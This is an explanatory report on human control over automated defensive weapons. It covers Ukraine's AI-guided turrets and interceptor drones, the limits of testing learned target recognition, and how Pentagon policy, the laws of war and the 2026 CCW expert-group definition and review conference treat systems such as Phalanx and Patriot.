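Russia launched about 63,000 attack drones at Ukraine in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*, published by the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media. That is roughly 230 a day, far too many to stop with scarce interceptor missiles, so Ukraine has put automated machine guns around its cities and front lines and built small drones that hunt other drones. Accounts of these weapons largely agree on what the software does but are less clear about what a person approves.

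| Weapon | Work done by software | Work done by a person | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line turret | Detects and tracks the drone, calculates its path | Confirms the attack with one button | In the loop |
| Sky Sentinel | Finds the drone by camera, tracks it and aims | Monitors, or authorises firing; accounts conflict | On or in the loop |
| MaXon interceptor drone | Flies to the target, identifies it, follows and strikes it | Selects the target and orders the attack | In the loop |
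| LITAVR interceptor drone | Takes off and chases the target | Not stated | Unknown |

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 10 military units are now equipped with a Ukrainian AI-powered turret* (2026) describes a turret that protects soldiers from drones guided by optical fibre. According to Army Technology, it appears to be an existing remote-controlled machine gun, the Khyzhak, with an AI module added. The gun waits for an operator to press a button, so Army Technology goes too far in calling it the apparent beginning of autonomous weapons at scale.

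Sky Sentinel is a heavy machine gun on a turning mount. Radar provides a drone's approximate position, a camera finds it, and software calculates how far ahead to aim, allowing for wind. In 2025 RBC-Ukraine quoted the developers as saying that the gun would detect, track and open fire "all on its own". ITC.ua gave a similar description but added that a person must authorise firing. The 2026 UNITED24 article describes an operator who "simply monitors the system". The accounts may differ because the gun has two modes, or because "authorise" means switching it on. The gun very probably can fire without approval, but it is unknown whether the crews around Kyiv let it.

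The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Next-generation interceptors* (2026) claims that the MaXon interceptor's technology automates 95 per cent of an interception. UNITED24 Media reports that the interceptor takes its targets from the national radar network. The percentage is a poor guide to human control because the remaining 5 per cent includes choosing the target and ordering the attack. RBC-Ukraine reported in July 2026 that another interceptor, LITAVR, was fully autonomous from take-off, but an operator could still choose its target, as with the MaXon interceptor.

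Even a clear approval step may give the operator little choice. Katola (2026), in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*, reports that faster Russian drones can cut the time mobile gun crews have to react from about a minute to as little as six seconds. Under the earlier assumptions about checking a track, six seconds is enough to notice a target and press a button, but about ten seconds short of the time needed to check what the target is.

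The danger of a hasty approval depends heavily on where the gun is used. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in February 2022, so an airliner is unlikely to come within range of a gun near Kyiv, but a friendly helicopter may well do so. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Puts AI-Guided Machine-Gun Turret on Helicopter to Hunt Russian Shaheds* describes a Khyzhak mounted on a helicopter, which has to fly in the same airspace as the drones it chases and at a similar speed. The U.S. Army (2026) published a paper recommending that it adopt cheap automated guns like Sky Sentinel. Such a gun would need much stricter limits around an American air base in peacetime than in Kyiv.

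The guns also endanger people on the ground. In NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026), the reserve officer Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi said that crews place them close to important infrastructure and that a falling warhead can explode at window height. He stressed that the guns fire only into the air, but bullets that miss also fall, which is why the US Army gave its land-based Phalanx self-destructing ammunition.

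Some of the new weapons no longer have a crew beside them. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that remote operators have intercepted drones from hundreds and even thousands of kilometres away. An operator at that distance can still approve or refuse a shot, but knows the surroundings only through cameras and radars. *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds* (Katola, 2026) reports that a Ukrainian brigade has also credited an armed ground robot with shooting down a jet-powered drone on 23 November 2026. It is unclear how much of that shot was automatic.

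It is also hard to judge how well the guns work. Vivdych (2026), in *Dozens of Russian drones fell to gun turrets over Kyiv*, reports the defence ministry's claim that the turrets shot down dozens of drones in a month. She points out that the ministry also credited turrets in one private project with more than 60 targets, the same number it had given two weeks earlier for all private teams. At least one of those descriptions is probably wrong. The ministry has not given the number of drones the guns fired at and missed, and about a third of Russia's jet-powered drones got past all defences in October.

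### Recognising a picture instead of a speed

According to UNITED24, Sky Sentinel's first task is to tell birds from drones. Phalanx avoids this problem by ignoring objects below a minimum speed, since no bird flies as fast as a missile. Small or slow drones can fly at the same speeds as birds and helicopters, so Sky Sentinel has to identify them by their appearance.

Software usually learns to tell drones from other objects by example. Engineers collect thousands of pictures labelled "drone", "bird" or "helicopter" and feed them to a program that contains millions of adjustable numbers. The program gives each picture a score for how closely it resembles a drone. Training gradually changes the numbers until drones mostly score high and everything else mostly scores low. The gun then treats an object as a target if its score passes a threshold, say 0.9. With a higher threshold, the gun fires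 at fewer birds but lets more drones through.

If a gun fires only at objects above a fixed speed, engineers can guarantee that it will never fire at a slow bird. They cannot get a similar guarantee by inspecting the millions of numbers in a trained classifier. It may give a gliding bird seen from below at dusk a target score of 0.95 for reasons its designers cannot identify, so they have to rely on tests.

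Tests give weaker assurance than people tend to expect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 per cent gives the highest error rate that a perfect result leaves plausible:

highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

A program that classifies 3,000 bird pictures without a mistake could still be wrong about one bird in 1,000. At that rate, 12 guns whose cameras each saw 500 birds a night could produce six false alarms a night. Lowering that possible error rate to one in 100,000 would take 300,000 pictures without a mistake.

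Even that result holds only for birds and skies like those in the pictures. A program tested in summer may do worse in fog or snow. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen found that automatic target recognition deteriorated rapidly in bad weather and cluttered surroundings. The software has improved greatly since, but its test results still depend on the test conditions. Guns that run the same program will also tend to make the same mistake, so getting the same result from a second gun adds little reassurance.

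Systems that follow fixed rules also make mistakes. In 2003, a Patriot computer classified a British Tornado as a missile, using criteria that people had written too broadly. The inquiry could identify those criteria, and engineers could narrow them. After a learned program makes a mistake, engineers can retrain it with similar pictures, but they then have to check that it hasn't become worse at something else.

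Learned recognition may still make fewer mistakes overall. A weapon trained to recognise helicopters by shape could spare one that a weapon triggered by speed would shoot down. Kayser and Pletsch put more weight on whether the user understands what will trigger an attack, and by that standard a weapon can become more accurate yet harder to control. How much this matters depends on the target. Unpredictable errors are tolerable in a gun that occasionally shoots a bird, but much less so in a sentry gun that has to distinguish a rifle from a walking stick.

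### Does "defensive" mean anything?

Critics of the word "defensive" have good evidence that it marks no technical boundary. The US Marine Corps has chosen a robotic machine gun called Bullfrog to protect its troops from drones. TechSpot reports that it also appears able to target people on the ground by itself, although its maker says an operator must order it to fire. Sentry guns look much like small versions of a ship's close-in gun. In both cases, engineers could reuse the cameras, motors and most of the aiming software in a weapon aimed at people.

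If "defensive" depends on what the user intends, nearly every weapon is defensive at some time. A border gun that shoots people is defending a border, and an air force can describe the Harpy as protection for its pilots. A purely protective weapon can also support an attack, as when Israel used tanks fitted with Trophy in its 2014 ground offensive in Gaza.

A good argument on the other side is that defenders have less time to decide. A defender cannot choose when a missile arrives, so waiting for approval may mean being hit. An attacker usually chooses when to strike and can often wait for a person to check the target. Weapons that hunt radars are a partial exception, because a radar may transmit only briefly and jamming may cut the weapon's link to its operator. Lack of time, the main reason for automatic fire, is generally a much stronger reason in defence than in attack, and is strongest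 against missiles and shells.

A weapon that waits for something to come at it also gives other people more control over their own safety. A fishing crew that knows a warship is nearby can keep its distance. If a loitering munition's search area is secret, people don't know which area to avoid.

Armed forces have acted as if such differences matter, but they have not drawn the line between defence and attack. Buyers of the Super aEgis II, a defensive gun, asked for human approval because it would be shooting at people. The US Army accepted automatic Patriot fire against missiles but advised against it for aircraft, though both uses are defensive. These choices depend much more on the target and the time available than on whether the weapon is called defensive.

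"Defensive" is therefore a useful first description of a weapon, but a poor test of whether it should fire by itself. The five limits are a better test, because each describes something a commander or engineer can set. Some limits are much easier to change than others. A Phalanx crew cannot make the gun hit a missile 50 kilometres away, but a Super aEgis II customer can switch the gun from requiring human approval to firing unsupervised by choosing another mode, and nobody looking at it from outside could tell.

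## How law and military policy treat defensive autonomy

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, so governments apply the general laws of war to them, and some add their own policies. Several of the limits that make a ship's gun more acceptable than an unsupervised sentry gun also appear in these policies and in treaty drafts. But these rules apply only to weapons that count as autonomous, and some definitions exclude Phalanx.

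### Is Phalanx an autonomous weapon?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons broadly, as weapons that select and engage targets "without human intervention" (quoted in Sari 2026, *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Phalanx fits this definition in automatic mode, because a sailor switches it on before there is a particular target to approve, and the gun later selects a target and fires without anyone approving it.

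The British Ministry of Defence formerly used a much narrower definition. Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose a course of action from several alternatives. Under that definition Phalanx was automated rather than autonomous, because it only tests how an object is moving and can't act on a captain's broader intention, such as protecting a convoy without provoking neutral ships nearby. In 2018 a House of Lords committee asked the government to bring its definition into line with those of other countries.

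A ban based on the British definition would have left every weapon described so far legal, including the Harpy, which searches a wide area for radars and attacks them without anyone approving each attack. A government could have supported such a ban without giving up any weapon it owned.

A total ban based on the ICRC's definition would forbid the automatic modes of Phalanx, Goalkeeper, Patriot and Aegis. It would outlaw Trophy altogether, which has no mode in which a person approves the shot. Navies would have to approve every engagement by hand, even against missiles that leave less than four seconds to respond.

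Few supporters of a broad definition of autonomous weapons want to ban missile defences. Since 2021 the ICRC has asked governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects users can't sufficiently predict, and to restrict the rest. A navy could then keep Phalanx in automatic mode against missiles, with limits on where and for how long. A broad definition therefore threatens missile defence less than it seems to, as long as the prohibitions attached to it are narrow.

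### The Pentagon's exemption

American policy also defines autonomous weapons broadly. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An older version, quoted by the Future of Life Institute, explicitly included weapons whose operators can override them. Phalanx is an autonomous weapon under this policy, although a person can stop it.

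The directive doesn't ban such weapons. It requires senior officials, including the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to review them before development starts and again before the armed forces receive them. Some defensive weapons skip this review if they meet four conditions:

1. Operators supervise the weapon and can stop it before it does unacceptable damage.
2. It selects and engages "materiel", meaning equipment, and not people.
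3. It provides local defence against an attack that is time-critical or that could overwhelm the defenders.
4. It protects a fixed installation with people in it, or the crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft that carries it.

The 2023 revision added a similar exemption for supervised weapons that protect deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels. Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets an operator has selected, are also exempt if they have no autonomous mode.

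| Weapon | Supervised? | Targets equipment? | Skips the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx on a crewed ship, firing at missiles | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trophy on a crewed tank | Only between shots | Yes | Probably |
| Sentry gun that can fire at people by itself | Depends on the mode | No | No |
| Sentry gun that can fire only at a target its operator selects | Not needed; it is semi-autonomous | No | Yes |

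Trophy is the hard case because its crew can switch it off only between shots. The first condition concerns unacceptable damage, so switching Trophy off after a mistaken shot is enough if the damage from that shot is acceptable. That is harder to argue when infantry are standing beside the tank, so whether Trophy is "supervised" depends partly on where the army uses it.

If a sentry gun with an automatic mode fails the second condition, the senior officials must review it, but they could still approve it.

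Limiting the exemption to "materiel" targets also leaves people at risk, because fast attack boats and fighter jets are equipment with people inside. An older version of the directive excluded "selecting humans as targets", which left the same gap. A Patriot battery guarding an air base against ballistic missiles would probably qualify for the exemption too, and in 2003 batteries set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles shot down an American F/A-18.

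The four conditions do not cover a weapon's surroundings, so Phalanx meets them whether it is in a crowded strait or in mid-ocean. The Pentagon's directive addresses surroundings through other requirements, which still apply to exempt weapons. These include realistic testing, a legal review and a design that lets commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A weapon must also keep its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop and request further instructions.

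The 2023 version appears to be still in force. Sari, who consulted sources as late as August 2026, cites it as the current policy.

### Checking a target that has not appeared yet

The laws of war also apply to defensive fire. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, the 1977 treaty that sets out most of the rules on attacks, defines an attack as violence against an adversary "whether in offence or in defence". The United States and Turkey have not joined it, but its main rules on attacks are widely accepted as customary law, which also binds states outside the treaty.

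Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may direct attacks only at military objectives. An anti-ship missile is obviously one, but a captain who activates Phalanx aims it at any object that meets certain criteria, and some of those objects may not be missiles. If the gun shoots down an airliner, the captain has not necessarily broken the rule, because the law allows for honest and reasonable mistakes. A court would ask what the captain knew about air traffic in the area and whether the settings made sense.

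The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A burst fired over empty sea to save a warship and its crew would normally meet this test, because the advantage is large and the burst endangers almost nobody. But a few hours later the ship may be among ferries outside a port with the gun still on, so the captain has to judge the danger again or switch the gun off.

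Most of the legal argument concerns precautions. Commanders must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a military objective. According to Sari, the ICRC suggests that the user of an autonomous weapon must complete this check before launching it. Sari argues that the user can't fully do so, because the duty concerns the actual object under attack, and nobody knows which object that will be when the weapon is activated.

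Sari divides verification into four parts, which can be applied to Phalanx as follows:

- **Gathering information.** The crew studies local traffic before activation, and the radar measures each object afterwards.
- **Judging whether the information is reliable.** The crew should know, for example, that the gun has no identification friend or foe (IFF) system.
- **Deciding what the law allows.** People decide in advance that a fast object flying low towards the ship is a missile and therefore a lawful target.
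- **Picking out the individual target.** The gun does this by itself, after activation.

The last part must come after activation, and so must some of the first part. This also affects proportionality. Commanders can weigh civilian harm against military advantage only once they know that the target is military, so if they can't fully establish that in advance, they can't finish judging proportionality in advance either.

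Sari's reading fits the accidents better than the ICRC's. The people who wrote Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles had in effect decided beforehand that anything meeting those criteria was a missile, and in 2003 a British Tornado met them. However carefully they had considered the category, they could not have known that this particular object was a jet, although narrower criteria would have excluded it.

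If part of the check happens after activation, as Sari's reading has it, and no person is involved at that point, a machine must be doing some of the verifying. But the ICRC holds that people may never delegate legal assessments to a machine. A possible answer is that the gun only measures speed and direction, while people have already decided what those measurements mean in law. This works for missiles, which have few lookalikes near the sea surface, but works badly for human targets, because nobody can reduce surrender or injury to a measurement in advance.

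Because the duty is to do what is "feasible", it also depends on the time available. In the earlier example, a Patriot crew had 260 seconds before it needed to fire at an aircraft, enough to ask another unit about the aircraft. A commander who left that decision to the computer would struggle to show that the crew had done everything feasible. When a missile gives a Goalkeeper crew less than four seconds, only the computer can check the target after activation, so the decision to activate the gun and the choice of settings matter more legally.

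Commanders must also cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military objective. This rule favours weapons that a crew can stop after launch, such as an Iron Dome interceptor with a self-destruct command.

### Who answers for a mistake

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not a computer chose the target. After the *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting legal liability.

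Holding a person responsible is harder. The Jerusalem Post's *UN 'killer robots' talks end without binding agreement, militaries resist* lists the people who might be held responsible as the commander who authorised the weapon, the soldier who configured it and perhaps the company that wrote the software. But a war crime normally requires intent, or at least recklessness. A captain who activated a gun after sensible checks and hit a civilian aircraft by mistake would have shown neither. Someone who left the gun on automatic beside a busy air route, knowing the danger, might have been reckless.

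Suing the manufacturer has not worked either. Relatives of passengers on Flight 655 sued the American government and companies that had worked on Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, holding that neither the government nor its contractors could be sued in this way over combat operations. The ruling applies only to part of the United States, but under it a victim's family may gain little by proving that software or a display was badly designed.

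Most of the known victims of automatic defensive fire belonged to the side that fired, and the laws of war give them little protection because the rules on choosing targets mainly protect civilians. Armed forces deal with such cases through inquiries and discipline. The US Navy relieved the captain of the *Gettysburg*, and an army board recommended a reprimand for the officer whose order released the missile at White's Hornet. Both actions were against the last person in the chain, although investigators had also found equipment or training faults that went back years.

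### The United Nations definition

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. ASIL Insights (2025) noted that international law still had no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon.

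An expert group under the treaty adopted a working definition by consensus on 4 September 2026. The definition, quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), covers a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, resulting in loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

The definition does not exempt defensive weapons. Shortly before the group adopted the report, its Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the words "is capable of" in the definition govern everything after them, according to an unofficial, software-generated United Nations transcript. A weapon's purpose and primary function do not matter, and the group had considered proposals based on them but adopted none.

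Phalanx therefore falls within the definition, because although it was designed to stop missiles, it can also shoot down an aircraft and kill the crew. Read literally, the definition even covers a Patriot battery whose operators approve every shot, because the battery can still fire automatically. This makes the definition broader than the ICRC's, which is usually applied to a weapon in a particular mode. Whether the definition covers Trophy is less certain, because nobody is aboard the grenades it shoots at. Its countermeasure may kill someone standing nearby, but it is unclear whether such a death counts.

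The chair also explained that a weapon does not select its targets, and so falls outside the definition, when people pick a specific group, such as a formation they have identified. The weapon does select them when people set only a category of target. An officer who looks at six tracks and approves all six has chosen a specific group. A captain who activates a rule for any fast, low object has set only a category, even if the weapon then hits the same six missiles.

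The phrase "operating together" could cover much more than guns and launchers. Earlier drafts required the parts to be "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! gives the example of a weather station that supplies data to a missile battery, which can fire without it. Under the old wording, the station would not have been part of the weapon. The chair thought the new wording meant the same thing, but EJIL: Talk! questions this because a network of sensors may supply data to a weapon even if nobody designed them as one system.

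A C-RAM battery uses several radars, and Patriot batteries pass tracks to one another. If each of these radars and batteries counts as part of an autonomous weapon, a government may have to put it through the legal review that Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires for new weapons. This would be a burden, but a review of the launcher alone would miss the cause when a false track from one unit's radar leads another unit to fire a missile.

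### Limits on target, place and time

The most detailed limits appear in an earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December. It calls on states to limit what types of target a weapon may engage by itself, how many times, for how long and over what area. It also asks them to keep weapons within "a defined perimeter", restrict them to military objects, and make sure that people can deactivate them in time. Without human intervention, a weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly, including through machine learning while in use.

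Phalanx would meet most of these limits without changes. Its range is short, and its small magazine limits how many times it can engage before someone reloads it. The "defined perimeter" would have to move with the ship. The draft sets no maximum duration, so a navy could leave the gun in automatic mode for a week and still argue that it had set a limit. A sentry gun that shoots at people would conflict with the restriction to military objects, but the draft introduces these measures with "should", so the restriction is weaker than a ban.

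The draft allowed for the "possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which might one day include missile defences. It also contained requests for states to reduce automation bias, train crews in a weapon's limitations and provide displays that crews can understand. These requests address the causes of the Patriot and *Vincennes* accidents better than the rules about targets do.

The expert group kept changing the text until the last week, so the December limits can't be treated as agreed. On 3 September, the chair removed a paragraph that Austria described as dealing with manufacturing, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Some delegations had rejected "shall" as treaty language, but "should" might have weakened existing duties. Switzerland called what remained a "minimum substantive basis". A few days later, according to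 the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. The final report kept a general requirement of human judgement and control.

Turkey came closest to claiming an exemption. It stated for the record that the text does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorised, "including for self-protection", and that human control need not be constant or direct at every stage. Turkey's interpretation does not bind other governments, but it describes how most navies already use Phalanx.

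The draft replaced "meaningful human control" with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase suits defensive weapons better because it allows for less human involvement against a missile than against an aircraft. It also makes it easier for governments to call any arrangement appropriate.

### The review conference of November 2026

The treaty's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to turn this work into binding law. Early in the week, a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). By about two o'clock on the last night, its supporters had dropped their demand for a binding result and were asking only to "negotiate" an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected both to the word "negotiate" and to the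 mention of prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

The conference gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to write a text. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that states will decide only afterwards whether the text should be binding. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the meeting, called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. Stop Killer Robots (formerly the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots) objected that this would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

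The Campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Press reports of nearly 100 supporters don't mention that some of these states were only open to negotiating. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries led the push for a binding instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law covers these weapons. In September, Russia had also said that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that each state should decide how to control them. Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post. China backed further work on rules, but only by consensus.

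All four of these countries make or use automatic missile defences, but needing to keep them is a weak reason to refuse a treaty. The ICRC's proposals would allow Phalanx and Iron Dome to fire at missiles, and the Campaign's 2020 guidance broadly accepted both systems, though Bode and Watts think that is too generous. A treaty along these lines would most heavily restrict weapons that target people or search wide areas.

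Defenders have a better reason to be cautious about the details. The September definition covers weapons based on what they can do, so a carelessly worded prohibition could ban Patriot along with the sentry guns. A rule requiring human approval for every engagement would leave ship guns unable to stop the fastest missiles. Governments could avoid both problems by basing the limits on targets and the time available, or by listing exceptions for supervised defence against munitions, much as the Pentagon has done.

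Løvold thinks states that want binding rules will now have to seek them outside the CCW, as governments did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. A majority could then adopt a treaty without Russian or American consent, but it would bind only the states that joined.
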